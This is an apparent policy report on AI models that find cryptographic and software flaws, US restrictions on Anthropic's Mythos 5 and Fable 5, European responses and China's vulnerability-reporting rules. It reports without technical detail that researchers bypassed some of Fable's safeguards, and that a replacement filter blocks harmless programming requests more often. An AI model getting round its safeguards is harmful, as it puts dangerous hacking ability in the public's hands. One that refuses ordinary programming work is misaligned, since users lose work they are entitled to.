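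Secrecy has worked before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing DES, an American encryption standard, discovered a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and agreed with the NSA to keep it secret. Academics did not publish the method until 1990, so for about 16 years most potential attackers did not know that other codes were vulnerable to it. DES's users were protected throughout.

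Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast that aired on the day of the Reuters report. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case, so his argument does not extend to everything an AI company might discover. He could also believe that the government should make the decision and still disagree with the pause.

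### The case against

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI found encryption weaknesses separately and within months of each other, which is some evidence for his view. They have not said whether they found the same ones.

In 1973, Clifford Cocks of GCHQ invented the encryption method now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three academics in Massachusetts independently invented it in 1977.

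As with zero-days, the value of secrecy depends heavily on how long the secret must last. If a rival has, say, a 20 per cent chance of making the same discovery each year, the secret has an 89 per cent chance of lasting until Anthropic and OpenAI finish migrating in mid-2027, but only a 41 per cent chance of lasting four years, until the first US government deadline. At 50 per cent a year, those chances fall to 71 and 6 per cent. Secrecy is therefore a good way to protect only those organisations that migrate quickly.

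This argument concerns keeping a discovery secret and has little bearing on whether to stop making discoveries. The case for stopping is weaker. A leak does more harm when there are more secrets to leak, but a rival can find a weakness whether or not Americans are looking for it. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that low estimate held for mathematics, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the lead.

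The new post-quantum standards also need testing, because cryptographers trust a method only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Valsorda found the lattice papers reassuring because AI companies had attacked the new standards and this seemed to be the best they could do. Chen's warning reportedly covered lattice problems. If the pauses cover them too, the companies have stopped testing the standards just as the government is telling everyone to adopt them. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's related argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

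Foreign researchers would also lose out. American AI companies employ many of them, and would have to seek exemptions or keep the most important work for US staff. Reuters' other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work after it was classified. Leading companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

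The NSA's conflict of interest is the hardest objection to answer. The agency protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and many foreign networks use the same encryption as American banks. The NSA helped strengthen DES, but it also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key. In 2014, NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the agency had built in a backdoor. If the NSA saw every important discovery first, it would have time to use a weakness before anyone fixed it, and the vulnerabilities equities process might not reassure people who can't see its decisions.

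Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the elliptic-curve weakness since 2015, when it dropped P-256. But the NSA may have done so simply because larger keys leave a bigger margin of safety for secrets that must be kept for decades. Soghoian says that only people with access to classified information can know.

He also wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. This could help, as the lattice episode shows. Anthropic gave those results to outside cryptographers before publishing them, so the public could read an expert assessment almost at once. With the undisclosed findings, people had to interpret posts on X, and the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries most that a rushed migration could take down important systems. Outside experts could say which systems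 can safely wait without revealing how the attack works.

The NSA therefore has a good case for delaying publication while people migrate, and a poor one for stopping the research.

### The last attempt

Reuters said a clearance requirement could be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. During that decade, the government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and American companies typically had to limit software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student used spare computers to break one of these keys in eight days. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials with legal authority recover the keys. Few people wanted the chip, and a researcher found a flaw in it in 1994.

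The export rules failed largely because encryption software was easy to copy and foreigners could write their own. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Some browsers and websites still supported the weakened encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it.

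The NSA can control these discoveries more easily than it could control encryption software in the 1990s, at least at first. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP then, but only a few companies have the models and computing power used to find these weaknesses, and they want to stay on good terms with Washington. They seem to have paused because the agency asked them to. The NSA's advantage will shrink as good models spread, and it will again face foreigners who don't have to obey it. A compulsory review that delayed publication might also lead to another lawsuit over free speech.

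An even closer precedent for the proposal dates from 1981, when a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but open research still grew into the field that now designs the world's encryption.

### Britain, the rest of Europe and China

The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment but said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive. The NCSC called for urgent action, but in line with its existing timetable, under which organisations should migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

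Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was "new", "valid" and separate from the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He added that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

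Whitehouse would not say who made the discovery or why the details were secret, and told journalists to ask the NSA. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. So even one of Washington's closest allies lets the NSA decide what to tell the public.

Little is publicly known about how other European agencies reacted in the first week. In 2025, EU governments had already agreed to migrate their high-risk systems by the end of 2030. That date now looks late for information that must stay secret for a long time, but the governments can't easily judge how late it is without knowing what the NSA knows.

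Beijing has given no clear public reaction either. China has been developing its own post-quantum standards since 2025, so it does not have to wait for American ones. Its current national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about which curves are weak, and the weakness extends to SM2, the NSA may have a new way to read Chinese secrets, and China has an urgent reason to find the same mathematics.

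## How has Washington restricted access, and how have its allies responded?

Washington has restricted access to the best hacking models mostly by pressuring the companies that make them. Its only publicly known legal order came in June 2026, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models worldwide for 18 days. The shutdown alarmed allied politicians. The EU in particular has large plans to depend less on American AI, but most of those plans have no settled funding yet.

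### Who received Mythos first

Anthropic imposed the first restrictions itself. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it had no plans to release the model to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before anyone else built a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

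Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and agreed to share what they learned where possible. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million per organisation, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Beyond the free allowance, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

People outside the project also benefited from the partners' patches. But a German bank, for example, could not use Mythos to check its own software, some of which is decades old.

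On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and that each had to meet security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access, though ENISA had only been offered it.

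Anthropic predicted in the same announcement that many other companies would have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This prediction looks about right, or even slightly cautious, since by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5.

Later in the year, Anthropic began to offer a product in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers can't give the model other instructions, such as to write an exploit. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals it has vetted.

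### The order of 2 June

The White House was ready to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as nearly identical to the postponed draft. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up a voluntary system. Under this system, the NSA's director uses classified tests to help decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models", and developers can let the government use those models for up to 30 days before other partners do. A developer can ask for a designation decision while it is still building a model. The developer and the government together choose the trusted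 partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

A company can refuse all of this without penalty, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. The order does not mention allies or define "trusted partner", so it is unclear whether a foreign bank could be one.

The 30-day period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The length matters because downloadable models trail the best American ones at hacking by only four to seven months. If a developer delays everyone else's access by 30 days, defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of that head start. With a 90-day delay, they could lose almost three-quarters of it.

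The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to keep them from duplicating each other's software scans, check the flaws they find and decide which to fix first. Other agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Eighteen days in June

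On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters also saw the letter. Its report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says officials feared that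 military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could guess which country a customer was in, but it had no reliable way to check their citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

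Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and public procedures.

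Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department the following Monday to negotiate. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June for Mythos 5, but not for Fable. A second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so foreign engineers at approved American companies could use the model again before any allied government could.

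On 30 June he withdrew the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying "a license is no longer required" for either model.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public | Small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
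| 26 June | Still off | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |
| 10 September | On sale, with a newer version out | ENISA confirmed to be testing it |

The withdrawal of the controls came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

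Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in more detail what the company agreed to do. Anthropic will give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work on a voluntary industry standard. The company had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so some of this extends existing work.

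It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Why lawyers called it novel

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately notify one company that it needs an export licence without first publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

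Using these powers on Fable and Mythos meant treating a customer's access to a model as an export. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable about a contract, the question travels to a data centre, perhaps in Virginia, and an answer comes back, but the model never leaves the data centre. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which there would be little need for if Commerce already had that power.

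It is also unclear whether these rules cover AI models. They control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the blueprint for a jet engine. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never said which item Mythos is required for. The definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, when nobody had AI models like Mythos in mind. An earlier rule, from January 2025, covered model weights, the files that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

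The ban's worldwide reach was also new. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners. The firm does accept that the models' capabilities gave the fear of diversion some factual basis.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, and warns customers that they could break such a rule without noticing. For example, if a company's sales software sends questions to Fable in the background and a Brazilian employee in Texas uses that software, American law may treat that use as an export to Brazil.

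Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, went to court, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. But the controls ended within three weeks, far faster than courts normally decide such questions, so the next company to receive such a letter will probably face the same uncertainty about the department's authority.

Other departments did not have to approve the letter either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not sign off on is-informed letters, according to S&P Global (2026). Several Democrats objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Mayer Brown suggests instead publishing a temporary control that states the technical threshold and applies to every developer. Companies would then at least know the threshold in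 advance.

### What followed for OpenAI and the rest

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without waiting for a letter. On 26 June it said that, at the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The company described the arrangement as a short-term step, and the wider release came in July.

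OpenAI's staged release resembled the voluntary system in the June order, which officials had not finished designing. It came two weeks after it had become clear what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's approval.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments concern the companies' own controls and give foreign governments no assurance that they will keep access to models they rely on.

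### ENISA's five-month wait

The European Commission asked for access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced it. By mid-May it had met with the company four or five times without getting access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). OpenAI was meanwhile offering its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses. Washington opposed any wider sharing of Mythos at the time, so Anthropic may not have been free to make the same offer.

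European banks were among the most worried, because they run a lot of old software and a failure at one can spread to others. The European Central Bank called banks together to discuss the danger, and finance ministers demanded access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Large American banks already had it, and some British financial firms had recently got it.

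Commission officials flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have active access. Many headlines had nonetheless treated the matter as settled.

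The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure in European hands. They also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to the *Financial Times* account in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The EU had the same reason to worry as any foreign bank that runs Mythos on its own code.

Eleven days after Bloomberg's report, the export order shut off Mythos 5. When Anthropic restored it for American organisations, it said it was still working with the US government to widen access for international partners. ENISA eventually got the model, and on 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, announced that the agency "is now testing it", as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, ENISA already had OpenAI's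 GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

ENISA obtained working access about 14 weeks after the offer and five months after the original launch. The export order accounts for 18 days of that wait. Security terms, approvals in Washington, or both took up the rest, but nobody has published enough detail to show how much of the delay each caused.

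The agency also received a model that was no longer the newest. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to its vetted partners on 1 September, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA had to do without it. GLM-5.3 had already come out in August, so ENISA missed the entire head start that Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's first members, although Mythos 5 still gave it one.

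ENISA's access does not help every European organisation, either, because national cyber agencies and banks will want to run the model on their own systems instead of going through ENISA. When Anthropic began selling Mythos 5 scans to its large corporate customers on 21 August, it announced no limit by country, so a large European customer could have had its code scanned while the Commission was still negotiating.

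### Did Europe shut itself out?

In a commentary for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, Ieva Ilves argued that Europe was responsible for its own exclusion. The EU's AI Act requires a developer that puts a powerful model on the European market to assess its risks, test it and cooperate with regulators. A developer that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ilves wrote that Anthropic may have avoided these duties by keeping Mythos in a closed research preview. Ilves also argued that Washington trusts its European allies less than it used to, and that the EU had no body able to test such a model securely. Britain had such a body, AISI, which was testing Mythos in April.

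Ilves advises Ukraine's digital ministry and WithSecure, a Finnish security company, both of which would benefit from closer European access to such tools. That does not make the argument wrong, but later events have undercut the part about regulation. OpenAI faces the same AI Act and offered its hacking model to European authorities in May. Anthropic itself put Fable 5 on sale worldwide in June, although it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so fear of European fines can't have been decisive for long.

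The point about testing is much stronger. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the EU AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while the British institute had a track record. The Commission later more or less agreed in its July plan for AI and cybersecurity, which admitted that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU and promised to help set up a European one in 2027.

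Technical competence can get a country onto Anthropic's list, but Washington can still overrule the company. Britain lost its access in June along with everyone else, despite having one of the best testing bodies in the world and a formal agreement to cooperate with the United States.

### What allied politicians said

British politicians were as upset as those in the EU. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain's security now depended on its AI capability. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports these reactions and the others below.

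In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that a country can be unplugged from infrastructure that others control. Bruno Retailleau, who is running for president in 2027, made nearly the same point. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. None of them could have built an alternative to Mythos while it was off, and most were speaking about the next decade.

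India's position is harder to judge from the June episode because its main public moves came earlier. At the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February, delegates discussed dependence on American AI and a possible coalition of middle powers. At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of computer chips and counter Chinese AI. India seems to want both American technology and protection against losing access to it.

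Japan already belonged to Pax Silica. The German Marshall Fund lists it with Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that control essential parts of the chip and AI supply chain, and argues that no export control on frontier AI can work without them. Japan therefore has more bargaining power than most countries, since American companies can't easily replace its suppliers. But that power works slowly, because a dispute over chip equipment takes months or years to do damage, while Anthropic switched off two models in an evening.

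### Money, law and procurement

The EU published its largest plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, so the plan can't have been a response to it. The package contains two proposed laws, one on semiconductors and one on cloud computing and AI. The second aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission hopes for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but has not settled where the money would come from.

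The procurement rules are also weaker than the name suggests. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads a group campaigning for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said American pressure had weakened it.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, deals directly with Mythos. It criticises the "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" for deciding who gets the best models. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are due to produce guidance on how companies should grant access to European organisations, and on what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws it. The Commission will also look at buying access jointly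 with member states. It promises a shared platform for testing AI on copies of critical systems, but participants must arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs.

None of this obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations from a Commission that still relies on negotiating for access. The Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. If the makers of the most capable models sold in Europe fail to deal with serious risks, it has been able since 2 August to fine them or ask for access to evaluate their models. These powers are for checking whether a model is safe, and would not entitle a Spanish power company to use it.

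Joint buying is the most promising idea in the plan. A single customer representing hospitals and power companies in 27 countries could demand a long notice period before any cut-off, which no hospital could get alone. The contract would not override an American export order, but it could at least commit the supplier to help customers move to another model.

| Measure | What it is | How far it had got |
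|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty package, 3 June | Two proposed laws and a €422 billion investment target | Not yet law, funding unsettled |
| Action plan, 7 July | Guidance, shared testing and a possible joint purchase | First parts due by the end of 2026 |
| European testing body | Public support for evaluating models | Due in 2027 |
| BNP Paribas and Mistral | A European alternative to Mythos | In development |
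| French domestic intelligence | Replacing Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company | Announced in June |

The project between BNP Paribas, a French bank, and Mistral, the leading French AI company, began during the spring standoff over Mythos. The Next Web expected it to continue whether or not ENISA got access. A bank is a sensible partner because it has a lot of private code to test a model on and can lose a lot of money when that code fails. But Mistral's models trail the best American ones, and the company has much less money to spend on catching up. In June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion, less than 1 per cent of the sum the Commission hopes to attract. Even a model that falls short of the best could be useful if European banks could run it on their own computers.

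France's decision to drop Palantir, an American data analysis company, is the firmest of these measures, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also changed suppliers. The German Marshall Fund sees both decisions as part of a move towards home-grown systems for national security data. They show that European agencies will give up American software when a workable substitute exists, but they are weaker evidence about frontier models, for which Europe has no equal substitute. The June shutdown probably didn't cause either decision, because agencies rarely choose a new supplier in a few weeks. The European Commission (2026) also plans a competition to develop AI for cybersecurity, supported by publicly funded data centres and a new investment fund.

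### Prudence or leverage?

The administration had a reasonable security worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the hacking ability of Mythos 5 from the public, and officials had a report that someone had found a way to bypass some of them. On 12 June they could not be sure how serious the bypass was. A short pause while experts checked would have been easy to defend.

The check seems to have favoured Anthropic. The company found that several older or weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration that the researchers had got from Fable. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can repeat the test, and the government lifted the controls soon afterwards. Anthropic also says that Commerce Department testers considered both its old and new safeguards extremely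 strong.

Even a more serious weakness in Fable would not explain the order's scope. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, so a weakness in Fable was no reason to take Mythos away from them. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers and Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Officials who only wanted the weakness fixed would have kept those people working on it. The fear that foreign spies might obtain Mythos better explains why the order covered it, but the government has published no evidence that any had tried.

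Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how serious a weakness must be before a government should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a scale to score methods of bypassing safeguards by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. Governments would need to do some of the scoring, because the companies would otherwise be judging their own safeguards.

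Others see the order as a way of gaining power over AI companies, and the best evidence for this is an answer Kessler gave at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat makes a voluntary arrangement hard to refuse. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 by then, and Anthropic had accepted conditions that cover models it hasn't built yet.

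This shows that the order gave the government leverage, but not that officials issued it to gain leverage. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts makes people suspicious, but a government determined to punish the company probably would not have relented within 18 days. Officials most likely panicked about a real danger, used the bluntest measure they had, and realized only afterward how effective it was.

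Washington's leverage has so far been over companies. No published account describes it asking an allied government for anything in return for Mythos. European hospitals and British researchers seem to have lost their access because nobody in Washington thought about them. That may worry their governments more than a demand would, since they could at least negotiate over a demand.

### Does restriction push allies towards other models?

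Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that Washington might gain leverage for a while by acting alone, but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. The German Marshall Fund says Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't restrict them. That argument has become stronger since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because governments can download the model and neither Washington nor Beijing can then switch it off.

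There is little evidence that allies have switched. Nolan and the German Marshall Fund report warnings and plans but give no figures for customers who left Anthropic. The outage was short, and most people could use Opus 4.8 during it. ENISA responded to its troubles with one American company partly by using models from another. European agencies would also have to trust a Chinese model to examine their most sensitive code, and many won't, even if it runs on their own computers.

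Home-grown models avoid that problem but cost far more. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questions whether Europe should pay to close a gap of a few percentage points, and prefers smaller, cheaper models and alliances with like-minded countries. Her approach is probably right for many public services, but it is riskier for finding software flaws, because a model that is only slightly behind overall can be much further behind at hacking, as Kimi K3 was.

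Europe could make a sudden cut-off less harmful even without a model as good as Mythos. A bank that has already practised moving its security checks to a second model, even a somewhat weaker one, could carry on working the next morning. In June, Anthropic had about an hour and a half's warning, while organisations that relied on Fable or Mythos had none.

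## How have China and Russia responded?

China has mainly sped up work it began before Claude Mythos existed. Its government has sponsored automated hacking contests since 2017, and since 2021 it has required companies to report software flaws to it within two days. Its newest steps are cautious. Beijing has proposed export controls on AI, and Chinese companies have begun to withhold some hacking ability from the models they publish. Russia's response is much harder to see, and most of its documented policy also predates Mythos.

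### The two-day rule

On 12 July 2021, China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued joint rules on vulnerabilities in software and hardware. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must check it, fix it promptly and report it to the industry ministry within two days. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that ignores a warning can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), and the person in charge up to 100,000 yuan.

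In China, people who look for flaws in other companies' products normally can't publish a flaw until the maker has dealt with it. They can't release tools for exploiting it or exaggerate the danger, and they can't share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign person or organization except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a bug in Windows may therefore tell Microsoft, but not a foreign government or a group like Project Glasswing.

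Lawyers differ on who has to report. Duan and Xie apply the two-day deadline to makers of products and say the rules only "encourage" everyone else to report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also applies the deadline to companies that operate networks. In practice, the government can put pressure on companies even where the rules only encourage reporting. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the people who maintain it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry.

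Beijing presents its rules on software vulnerabilities as a security measure. The first article of the 2019 draft gives prompt patching as the purpose, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). The final version forbids anyone to use a flaw to endanger network security, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021).

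The defensive case for the system is stronger than critics usually admit. In *Sleight of hand*, the most detailed study of the system, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) point out that Chinese security firms could use the reports to detect attacks before a patch exists. American firms often learn of a flaw only when it becomes public or when somebody uses it to attack a customer. But Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese firms see all the reports.

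### Do the spies benefit?

They have a legal route to the reports. The rules require the industry ministry to share what it receives with the police and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT passes information about flaws to partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency. Another partner, the security company Topsec, has worked for the Chinese military.

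The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database, which predates the 2021 rules and is separate from them. In 2023 it had 151 member companies, up from 15 in 2016. Members in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso add up the minimums for all members and get at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They think the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates these for offensive use. This is an inference, but a reasonable one because the agency's job includes hacking.

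In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) was unusually slow to publish some of the most dangerous flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were using. The MSS later altered the publication dates. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called China's 2021 rules on reporting flaws a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

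In leaked chat logs from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, employees discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

Foreign companies may get little in return for reporting flaws to the Chinese government. CNCERT's public database of flaws in industrial equipment listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Part of the fall could have an innocent explanation, because the new rules discourage publication before a patch exists. But one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the government and heard nothing back about flaws that others had found in its products.

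So the intelligence services very probably benefit, but none of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an intrusion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) is more definite, stating that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

AI could make the system much more productive for spies, even though flaws go out of date quickly. If the government hears of *n* flaws a year and each stays unpatched for another *t* days, the average number it can use at any moment is

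usable flaws = *n* × *t* / 365

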